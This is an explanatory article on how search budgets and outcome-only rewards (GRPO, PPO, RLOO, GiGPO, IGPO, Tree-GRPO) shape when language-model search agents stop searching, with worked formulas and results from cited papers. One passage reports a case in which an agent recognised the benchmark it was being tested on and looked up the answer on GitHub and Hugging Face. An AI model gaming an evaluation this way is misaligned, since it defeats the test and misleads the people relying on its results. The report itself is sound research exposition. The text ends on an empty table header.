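# How tool-call budgets shape the search behaviour of language model agents trained on final-answer rewards

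## How a search agent works and how it is trained

A search agent is a language model that can call a search tool several times before it answers a question. Such agents are useful when no single document holds the answer, or when the model doesn't already know it. Since early 2025 researchers have trained them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and the training procedure makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Often the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Every such training run also limits how much the model can search in each try, because searches take time and their results take up memory. This limit affects what the model learns, including when to stop searching.

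### One question through the loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete run by a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The model has to find the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance *Curious* was born. This is a two-hop question, meaning that the model must find one fact (who the singer is) before it can look up another (where the singer was born).

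The model first noted what it had to find out, then searched for "Curious frag­rance information". The search tool returned an encyclopedia passage naming Britney Spears. The model then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and got a passage that places her birth in McComb, Mississippi. Although it now had the answer, it ran a third search, on the location of McComb, before responding. Jin and colleagues interpret this search as the model verifying its conclusion. But the model wrote that it still needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" is, which looks more like confusion than checking. Either way, the search did not change the answer, so it is an example of over-search, the term for calls that do not raise the chance of a right answer. A comparison model, which had learned to reason without a search tool, guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

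Search-R1 keeps the parts of a run apart with four pairs of tags, short labels that open and close a stretch of text:

| Tag | Who writes the text inside | In the *Curious* run |
|---|---|---|
| think | the model | a note that it must find the singer behind the fragrance |
| search | the model | "Britney Spears birthplace" |
| information | the search program | a passage giving her birthplace |
| answer | the model | McComb, Mississippi |

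An ordinary program runs the loop. When the model closes a search tag, the program pauses it, sends off the query, pastes the top three passages between information tags and lets the model continue. If the model stops without producing a query or an answer, the program inserts a sentence asking it to rethink. The run ends when the model closes an answer tag or reaches the maximum number of actions, which Jin and colleagues set at four. They nevertheless tell the model in the prompt that it can "search as many times as you want". The *Curious* run used all four actions, with three searches and an answer.

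A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes one token at a time. Its context is the text it can draw on when writing the next token, which includes the question, its own earlier text and all the passages retrieved so far. Context length is limited. In the Search-R1 training runs, a whole sequence had to fit into 4,096 tokens, and each batch of retrieved text could take up to 500 of them. An attempt (also "rollout" or "trajectory") is one run on one question, from the question to the final answer or the cut-off. A turn is one cycle in which the model writes, calls a tool and reads the result. Some papers call this a step or round.

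The remaining term is policy, which means the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write the loop in symbols. At turn *t* the policy π produces some reasoning τₜ and an action aₜ, with probabilities that depend on the history

hₜ = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

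where q is the question and each o is what the tool returned. An action is either a tool call or a final answer. Stopping therefore needs no mechanism of its own. At every turn, answering competes with searching for probability, and training can tip the balance either way.

The number of searches can exceed the number of search turns because some agents send several queries in one turn. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GLM 5.1, a large open model, averaged 1.87 queries per search turn, while others sent one at a time.

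### Learning from scores instead of worked examples

The older way to teach a model a skill is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect worked solutions that include searches and adjust the model until it would probably write the same tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own searches. It makes several attempts at each question, which differ because it samples tokens at random according to its own probabilities. One attempt may search twice, another may answer from memory, and a third may use a badly worded query. A program scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable, and moves on to new questions. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in much the same way. The parameter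 update excludes the retrieved passages because the model did not write them.

The procedure can only strengthen behaviour that the model happens to try, which is a problem if the model doesn't search. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that one of their models, built on Meta's Llama, skipped retrieval entirely if they rewarded answers from the start. They therefore began with a short stage of 350 questions that rewarded correct format and at least one search, whatever the answer, and started rewarding right answers only after that stage.

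Song and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning directly with imitation. They trained the same starting models with each method, using 8,148 questions with 16 attempts at each for reinforcement learning and 4,768 worked solutions for imitation. Averaged over three question sets, the reference answer appeared in the model's answer 60.6% of the time after reinforcement learning and 50.1% after imitation for a model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and 58.2% against 48.2% for Llama. The amount of training also differed, so the gap of about ten points can't be attributed to the method alone. One of their examples shows a difference in how the models search. Asked when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died, the imitation-trained model wrongly recalled that this was George III and searched only for the date of his death. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched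 for who the last king was, found William IV, and then looked up the date.

Earlier search agents relied on elaborate prompts or on imitating demonstrations. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that good demonstrations are hard to produce in quantity. Meanwhile, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had shown that reinforcement learning could greatly improve step-by-step reasoning, in DeepSeek's case with simple rule-based scores. In March 2025, Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch added a search tool to this kind of training. Jin and colleagues report that the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, trained with Search-R1, answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven question sets. The same training without search gave 27.6%, and an untrained model that received one batch of passages along with the question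 reached 30.4%.

In both Search-R1 and ReSearch, the number of searches per attempt rose during training, although neither reward gave credit for searching. Searching more helped the agents answer more of these questions correctly.

### Wikipedia questions and exact match

Most of this early work tests agents on multi-hop question sets, four of which recur, and lets the agents search only a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Using a fixed copy makes experiments repeatable and cheap.

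*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Many require first identifying an intermediate "bridge entity". For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, one must first identify Thom Yorke. Others ask for a comparison, such as which of two basketball players has been on more teams.

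2WikiMultiHopQA comes from *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which generated questions from Wikipedia and the fact database Wikidata, using templates and logical rules such as "the father's father is the paternal grandfather". MuSiQue is harder. To build it, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (*MuSiQue*, 2021) joined single-hop questions into about 25,000 chains of two to four hops, in which each step depends on the one before. One example is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" *ConRAG* (2026) reports that 1,252 of the 2,417 answerable validation questions have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four, so about half need only two lookups in principle. Bamboogle is a hand-written set of 125 two-hop questions that a popular internet search engine could not answer. Each additional right answer raises the score by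 0.8 points.

The usual score is exact match, which gives one point if the agent's answer is the same string as the reference answer and zero otherwise. It is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it is strict about wording. In *ReSearch*, Chen and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways. Their seven-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model got 43.5% on HotpotQA by exact match and 63.6% when another language model judged whether the meaning agreed. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same scoring rule.

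Another weakness of HotpotQA for studying search is that its facts come from Wikipedia, which models are trained on. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool with a generator that returned only false documents. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, at medium reasoning effort, still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. An agent can therefore earn much of the reward on such questions with little searching, so a low search count on them does not necessarily mean that it stopped too soon.

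### Questions that take dozens of searches

BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, is much harder to answer from memory. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote the questions to be hard to solve, with short answers that are easy to verify, and confirmed that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, failed on them. Agents normally search the live web, which makes results hard to reproduce. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps 830 of the questions and provides a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which those supporting the answers were checked by hand. When Rousseau and colleagues gave agents false documents on this set, accuracy fell almost to zero.

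Agents that search as little as those of early 2025 do badly on BrowseComp-Plus. With the best retriever tested, a Search-R1 model of 32 billion parameters averaged 1.7 searches per question and got 10.4% right, while OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 21.7 searches and got 70.1%. GPT-5 is a stronger model in every respect, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of searching more. The open model gpt-oss-20B allows a closer comparison, because it was tested at two settings of reasoning effort. It averaged 1.9 searches and got 13.4% right at the low setting, and averaged 23.9 searches and got 34.6% right at the high one, although it also reasoned at greater length between searches. Small models still score poorly. *CAFE* (2026) reports that the best of several training methods raised the exact-match score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on BrowseComp-Plus only from 4.4% to 7.7%. Most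 controlled experiments on search limits use open models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters, so their results on the Wikipedia sets cannot be assumed to carry over to the longer searches in BrowseComp-Plus.

Attempts have become much longer. Search-R1 allowed four actions and R1-Searcher eight retrievals. In September 2025, *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* reported a 17.5% success rate on attempts with more than 40 rounds of tool calls. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues tested six open models on BrowseComp-Plus with a cap of 128 turns, and the median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33 depending on the model. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent that works with images as well as text reached a correct answer after 75 tool calls. The paper singles out this attempt as unusual. During it, the agent came across the name of the benchmark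 it was being tested on and looked for the answer on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data.

Longer searches do not reliably produce better answers. Among the six models that Liu and colleagues tested, the most accurate, GLM 5.1 at 74.1%, had the lowest median number of searches, and the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b at 38.0%, had the highest. Wrong attempts were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to agents continuing to search because they have not found the answer, which would make a long search more a sign of difficulty than a cause of failure. The number of searches alone therefore cannot show whether an agent searched too much or too little.

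A score based only on the final answer doesn't measure whether each search was useful. Under Search-R1's limit of four actions, an attempt that needed four searches before it could answer received no reward, however sensible its plan. The *Curious* attempt received full reward even though it used one of its searches to look up a fact it already had. This raises the question of what an agent learns from a search limit when training scores only the answer.

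## Rewarding the final answer and comparing attempts at the same question

The effect of a search limit on an agent depends on how training uses the final-answer score to update the model. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the scores of several attempts at the same question. The limit affects training through these scores, because it helps determine which attempts reach a right answer.

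### Scoring the final answer

An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer. Search-R1, for example, uses exact match as its outcome reward. The scoring program usually converts the answer and the reference to lower case and strips their punctuation before comparing them, as *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the fraction of words in the agent's answer that also occur in the reference, and R is the fraction of words in the reference that also occur in the agent's answer, then

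F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the *Curious* example, where the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" has P = 1 and R = 1/2, which gives an F1 of about 0.67. The answer "Jackson, Mississippi" gets 0.5, even though it names the wrong city. Both answers score zero under exact match.

Another language model can also judge whether an answer means the same as the reference. This allows more variation in wording but adds a model call for every attempt. *GRASP* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent on token F1, with smaller rewards for how it searched, and used GPT-5-mini as a judge only for evaluation.

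Researchers disagree about whether F1 or exact match trains better agents. In R1-Searcher, Song and colleagues got their best results with F1 and their worst with exact match. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. Their seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 42.2% after training on exact match and 39.1% after training on F1. During the F1 run, the agent increasingly gave no answer. Xu and colleagues point out that a missing answer scores zero, just like a wrong one. But this is equally true of exact match, so it doesn't explain why only the F1 run collapsed. When they subtracted 0.1 from the reward each for not answering and not searching, the F1-trained agent recovered and averaged 42.9%.

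Developers often add a format reward for using the tags correctly, since the search program can't act on a query with broken tags. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* tested the following scheme, with λ set to 0.2 or 0.4 depending on the size of the model:

| | Correct format | Broken format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

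With GRPO, this raised the average score of the seven-billion-parameter base model from 35.0% to 42.0%, but the instruction-tuned version's score fell from 39.6% to 37.8%. If λ is too large, the model learns to format its attempts well at the expense of correct answers. Other projects use penalties instead, such as *SIGHT* (2026), which gives −0.5 or −1 to attempts that break the required structure, whatever their answer. Search-R1 has no format reward because its model already followed the format well enough.

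### From scores to advantages

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning. For each question, the current policy generates a group of G attempts. If attempt i receives the reward rᵢ, its group-relative advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

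If two attempts in a group of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes that with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a right attempt is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right attempts, so each right attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in the group are right.

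If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Every token that the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, +1.73 if the attempt was right and −0.58 if it was wrong. Training can therefore reinforce a pointless search or discourage a good one. Methods that score single steps are meant to correct this.

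### The objective

Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, which Jin and colleagues use in the GRPO version of Search-R1:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ mᵢₜ · min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| θ, π_θ | the model's parameters, and the policy they produce | |
| E | the average over questions and the attempts at them | |
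| G | number of attempts per question | 5 |
| i, t | attempt i and the token at position t in it (here t counts tokens, not turns) | |
| mᵢₜ | 1 if the model wrote the token, 0 if the search tool supplied it | |
| Lᵢ | number of tokens the model wrote in attempt i | |
| ρᵢₜ | the token's probability under the policy now being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the attempt | |
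| ε | clipping width | 0.2 |
| KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | a measure of how far the policy has moved from a frozen copy of the starting model | |
| β | weight of the penalty for moving away | 0.001 |

Without clipping, the central term would be ρᵢₜAᵢ, which increases when tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from one batch of attempts. For example, if the model gave a token a probability of 10% when it generated the attempt and the advantage is positive, raising the probability increases the objective only up to 12%. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 8%. This limit is useful because training uses each batch for more than one update. Search-R1 splits each batch of 512 into two parts and updates the model after each, so by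 the second update the model has changed slightly since it generated the attempts.

Implementations average over tokens in different ways. The formula above first averages within each attempt, so all attempts carry equal weight and each token counts for less in a long attempt than in a short one. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, instead average over all tokens in the group, which gives long attempts more weight. They also omit the KL penalty and use different clipping widths for increases and decreases.

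### Leaving out the retrieved text

The factor mᵢₜ, usually called the loss mask, excludes the tokens of retrieved passages from the calculation. These passages make up a large part of many attempts, since each search in Search-R1 can add up to 500 tokens. Without the mask, training would make the model more likely to produce the retrieved encyclopedia text after a right attempt and less likely after a wrong one, even though the model didn't write that text. The passages still influence learning because the probability of each later token depends on them.

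Jin and colleagues trained the same models with and without the mask. The seven-billion-parameter base model scored an average of 43.1% with it and 34.3% without it, and the three-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with it and 26.2% without it. Most later search agents use the same mask.

### PPO and RLOO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an older method from OpenAI, and GRPO takes its clipped objective from it. PPO trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict the reward from the text so far, so it doesn't need a group of attempts. With the settings in Search-R1, and leaving the KL penalty aside, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 before a search and 0.7 once the results are in. If the final answer is right and earns a reward of 1, the tokens of the query get an advantage of +0.7 and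 the tokens after the results get +0.3. PPO can therefore treat different parts of an attempt differently, if the critic predicts well. The critic is typically as large as the model, and dropping it roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training, according to Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends for language models, compares attempts as GRPO does but with a simpler formula:

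Aᵢ = rᵢ − (the average reward of the other G − 1 attempts).

RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same question, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward produces small advantages. *Long-MDR*, which uses RLOO, gives the example of two attempts with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30, whose advantages are +0.50 and −0.50. If the rewards differed by only 0.02, the advantages would be +0.02 and −0.02. GRPO would produce the same pair of advantages in both cases. This matters with F1 rewards, where one extra word can create a gap.

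For a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, the two formulas give these advantages:

| Right attempts | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | RLOO, right | RLOO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

RLOO also gives every attempt zero advantage when all the attempts get the same reward. PPO can still produce a nonzero advantage then, because the critic's prediction is rarely exact. But if the model fails a kind of question every time, a good critic will learn to predict zero reward for it, and the advantage will shrink towards zero.

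### The chance that a group teaches anything

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO and RLOO learn only from mixed groups, which contain at least one right and one wrong attempt. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all G attempts are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

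| Chance that one attempt is right | G = 5 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At a success rate of 5%, about two in three groups of eight give the model no training signal. Doubling the group to sixteen raises the chance of a mixed group to 0.56 but takes twice the compute. The formula is symmetrical, so questions the model gets right 95% of the time are just as likely to produce mixed groups as those it gets right 5% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that the success rate must be between about 18% and 82% for at least four in five groups to be mixed.

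Once a group contains both right and wrong attempts, the exact mix matters less. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 with one right attempt and peaks at 0.50 with four, so a single success gives about two thirds of the maximum update strength. The main difficulty with hard questions is therefore getting the first right attempt.

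This problem especially affects questions that need many searches. Suppose that each necessary search succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, and that the agent cannot guess the answer. A question that needs two searches then has a success rate of 64%, and 97% of groups of eight are mixed. With ten searches, the success rate is 11% and 60% of groups are mixed. With twenty, the figures are 1% and 9%. If the limit allows fewer searches than the question needs, the success rate is zero and larger groups do not help. The agent therefore learns mostly from questions it can already answer some of the time within its limit. Raising the limit makes longer searches possible, but the agent learns from them only if some of them succeed.

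*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems with almost no successes the "dead zone". A model trained with ordinary GRPO failed all sixteen tries on about 65% of a set of hard reasoning problems, which did not involve search. DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, discards groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) explains. This keeps them from diluting a batch, but the model still learns nothing from the discarded questions.

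Larger groups require more computation and can also make training less stable. Jin and colleagues compared groups of one, three and five in Search-R1 and found that larger groups learned faster but were more likely to collapse, with the reward falling suddenly and not recovering. The final scores were 41.0% for groups of one, 36.3% for groups of three and 35.0% for groups of five. With a group of one there is nothing to compare, so the method reduces to REINFORCE, which uses the reward directly. For collapsed runs they tested the last usable version of the model, so the lower scores partly reflect shorter training.

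Partial credit is another way to make rewards differ within a group of attempts at the same question. Jayadas and colleagues trained a very small model, the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, with groups of five attempts, running each of three rewards three times. Over the first 180 training steps, the best average scores were 27.1% with exact match, 30.5% with F1, and 30.7% with F1 plus a minimum of 0.1 for wrong answers in the correct format. The untrained model scored 9.2%. Exact match came last in all three repetitions, even though it was also the test measure.

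Jayadas and colleagues suspect that too few groups were mixed. They did not record how many were, but fewer than 5% of attempts matched exactly at the start of training, so by the formula at most about 22% of groups can have been mixed under exact match. Their explanation is therefore plausible, but exact match may just be slower, since one of the exact-match runs continued for longer and rose to 31.8%. Partial credit is also limited for search agents because F1 measures shared words, not progress in the search. An agent that has found three of the four facts it needs may still score zero.

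### What Search-R1 found

Jin and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with three and seven billion parameters, and later with 14 billion. The training questions came from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-hop questions. The agents trained for 500 steps and searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with E5, a retriever that matches passages by meaning. Five of the seven test sets were not used in training.

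All the comparison methods used the same starting models, and those that retrieved used the same passages. These are the average exact-match scores, with the better of the two model versions where Jin and colleagues tested both:

| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 13.4% | 18.1% | 22.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
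| One retrieval before answering | 27.0% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Search-R1 | 32.5% | 43.1% | 47.9% |

Jin and colleagues' headline gains are relative improvements over a single retrieval. They are 41% (12.7 percentage points) for the seven-billion-parameter model and 20% (5.5 points) for the three-billion-parameter one. The three-billion-parameter base model hardly improved on the hardest multi-hop questions, scoring 4.9% on MuSiQue against 4.7% with a single retrieval. Most of its gain came from simpler questions.

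These main results come from PPO. In a direct comparison, GRPO learned faster, but its reward eventually collapsed, while PPO remained stable. GRPO's final scores were slightly higher for three of the four models, by no more than about one percentage point. For the fourth, the seven-billion-parameter base model, PPO reached 43.1% and GRPO 35.0%.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the collapse partly to the shared advantage. In its experiments with a three-billion-parameter model, about 60% of wrong attempts late in training began with a search that found the same documents as a right attempt. GRPO penalised these searches along with the wrong answers. This also made right attempts less probable, and the updates eventually grew out of control.

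Later work only partly reproduced the Search-R1 scores. Jayadas and colleagues tested the published three-billion-parameter GRPO models and came within 2.5 percentage points of the reported results. Xu and colleagues retrained the seven-billion-parameter model and reached 40.3% instead of 43.1%. A difference of two or three points between training methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the researchers repeated the runs.

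In the first 100 steps of Search-R1's training of the seven-billion-parameter base model, attempts became much shorter as the model dropped filler words, and the reward rose only slightly. After that, the model searched more often, attempts grew longer and the reward rose sharply.

### Learning when to search

An agent can learn from these comparisons when to search, even though individual searches are not scored. Suppose that all eight attempts in the earlier group, which had two right answers, began with the same search. Four attempts then answered immediately, all wrongly. The other four searched again, and two of them were right. The advantages of the four that searched again add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 ≈ +2.31, and those of the four that answered immediately to 4 × −0.58 ≈ −2.31. The update therefore tends to make a second search more probable at that point and an immediate answer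 less probable. If the second search had instead returned misleading passages and lowered the success rate, the update would tend to have the opposite effect.

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* provides good evidence that search behaviour depends in this way on how useful searching is. It reports training the same seven-billion-parameter model with PPO and the same kind of reward, but with search engines of different quality. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped searching. With BM25, an older keyword-matching method, it searched more and more often to make up for poor results. With the stronger E5 retriever, it settled on a moderate number of searches.

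The training algorithm also affects the number of searches. Xu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model on exact match with three algorithms, and the resulting agents had similar accuracy:

| Algorithm | Searches, single-hop questions | Searches, multi-hop questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1.02 | 1.68 | 43.7% |
| GRPO | 1.03 | 1.84 | 43.3% |
| PPO | 1.96 | 1.98 | 42.2% |

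The PPO agent searched about twice per question, regardless of difficulty, while the other two agents adjusted how often they searched to the difficulty of the question. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic failed to detect redundant searches. Their three-billion-parameter models always searched once, whichever algorithm they were trained with.

Training doesn't always increase the number of searches. In the longest F1 run by Jayadas and colleagues, the 0.8-billion-parameter model went from 6.6 tool calls per attempt to 3.4 while its accuracy rose. It searched a great deal at first, and many early attempts reached the 8,192-token limit without an answer. Jayadas and colleagues think this limit acted as a hidden penalty on length, though they did not test this by changing the limit.

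Training this way requires the agent to try different things. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, rarely managed to call the search tool early in training, so there were few successful searches to reinforce. According to *An Empirical Study*, it reached only 10.0% with GRPO, compared with 42.0% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The agent also needs to try stopping at different points. If every attempt in a group searches three times, comparing them cannot show whether two searches would have been enough. Some methods deliberately create this variation by drawing a different search budget for each attempt.

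The basic method also doesn't discourage unnecessary searches when they do no harm. If all eight attempts are right, each gets an advantage of zero, whether it used one search or four. Some developers therefore subtract from the reward for each search, and others reward single steps. But these additions don't reliably improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared an outcome-only reward with three methods that give credit to single steps, and the outcome-only reward had the highest average score in three of five settings.

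## Lucky guesses, wasted searches and credit for single steps

Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, it can reinforce a useless search in a successful attempt and discourage a good one in a failed attempt. It can also reinforce a lucky guess, in which the agent recalls the right answer from memory and ignores the passages it found. Two experiments by Zhao and colleagues show how much these errors matter.

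### Questions whose evidence was missing

Zhao and colleagues trained agents on 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. These datasets mark the documents that support each answer, so researchers can check whether an agent could have found them. The evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 questions was missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many later projects use.

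This would do little harm if the agent always failed on such questions, since a group of wrong attempts produces no training signal. But an agent trained with the Search-R1 method answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once in eight attempts:

| Result of the eight attempts | Questions | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 1,624 | none |
| All right | 831 | none |
| Mixed | 866 | favours the right attempts |

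The mixed groups made up about 10% of the training set. Zhao and colleagues suspect that most of the right answers in them came from memory. Some may instead have come from another passage containing the same fact, or from guessing on a comparison question, which is easy with two options. The agent did not get any of these answers by finding the marked evidence.

Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents and retrained the agent. Its average score rose from 43.7% to 49.5%, with both versions tested on the completed copy. Three methods that give credit to single steps gained between 2.1 and 5.4 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the documents matter more than the training algorithm. That is clearly true of the original copy, where all four methods scored within about 1.5 points of each other. On the completed copy their scores differed by up to 4.9 points, so the choice of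 algorithm mattered there too.

The unanswerable questions seem to have hurt training. When Zhao and colleagues removed them and trained on the remaining 5,679, scores differed by at most about one point depending on which copy the agents searched. All four methods also scored higher than they had with the original copy and all 9,000 questions, despite training on over a third fewer questions.

Missing evidence also changed how much the agents searched, but the direction varied by agent. The Search-R1 agent averaged 2.23 searches after training on the original copy and 1.72 after training on the completed one. The other three agents searched less after training on the original copy.

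### Three ways to credit a single step

Step-level credit is a training signal for single turns rather than the whole attempt. Zhao and colleagues compared three such methods, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, with the plain outcome reward.

GiGPO comes from Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. It looks for points where several attempts reach the same state and compares what the agent did next. One of their examples is from WebShop, a simulated shopping site. From the same page of results, an agent in one attempt clicked the wrong item, went back, clicked the right item and succeeded. In another attempt it went to the next page and failed. To rank the three clicks, GiGPO uses the discounted return. If the only reward R comes at the final step T, an action at step t has the return

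Rₜ = γ^(T−t) · R,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The right item gets the highest return, the wrong item a lower one because it came further from the end, and the next page gets zero. GiGPO normalises these returns among the actions taken from the same state and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage.

In a search agent, this discount favours stopping early. Suppose that three attempts reach the same state after one search and all end with the right answer. With γ = 0.9, the action taken at that point gets the following credit:

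| What the agent did from that state | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 1.00 | +1.11 |
| Searched once more, then answered | 0.90 | +0.21 |
| Searched three more times, then answered | 0.73 | −1.32 |

GRPO would treat these attempts alike. Weakening the discount hardly helps, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so the advantages with γ = 0.99 are almost the same as with a stronger discount. If searching affects the result, the discount works much like a penalty on each search. With γ = 0.9, another search raises the expected reward before normalisation only if it increases the chance of a right answer from, say, 50% to more than about 56%.

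*Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang et al.) introduces IGPO, which rewards a search for making the reference answer more probable. After each turn, IGPO computes the log probability that the model would produce that answer. The reward for the turn is the change in this log probability since the previous turn. If a search raises the probability from 5% to 20%, its reward is log(0.20/0.05) ≈ 1.39, and if the probability stays at 5%, the reward is zero.

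This can make agents search longer because searches earn credit even when the attempt fails. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong, their final answers earn nothing and the outcome doesn't favour any of them, but searches that made the reference answer more probable still earn a reward. Zhao and colleagues argue that information gain then dominates the update and pushes the agent to search too much. They did not test this explanation separately, and it only accounts for agents searching more when searches are informative, not for agents adding useless searches. A search that changes nothing has a raw reward of zero, and IGPO subtracts the group's average, so such a search should lose credit whenever searches help on average.

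*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents Tree-GRPO, a training method in which attempts at a question branch. The model first completes a few attempts. The training program then picks random turns in them and has the model continue again from those points. Suppose two branches share their first search, but one ends in a right answer and the other in a wrong one. Within this tree, the right branch has an advantage of +1 and the wrong branch −1. The shared search receives both, which roughly cancel, so the training signal applies mainly to the steps after the split. Because a tree has few branches, the method also compares all attempts at the question.

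Branching also saves computation. One full attempt plus three branches that start halfway through uses as much computation as 2.5 separate attempts but yields four results. Ji and colleagues estimate that branching gives about 1.5 times as many attempts for the same number of tokens and tool calls. Comparing branches does not inherently favour fewer or more searches.

### Comparing the four methods

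Zhao and colleagues trained all four methods in the same software, with the same questions, the completed Wikipedia copy and a limit of four tool-call turns, which they varied in a separate experiment. Only the learning rate differed between methods, to prevent collapse. They used three models and two formats for tool calls: the tags from Search-R1, and Hermes, a format that the Qwen models already knew. The table gives the average exact-match score over five question sets, with the average number of searches in brackets:

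| Model and format | Search-R1 (outcome only) | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
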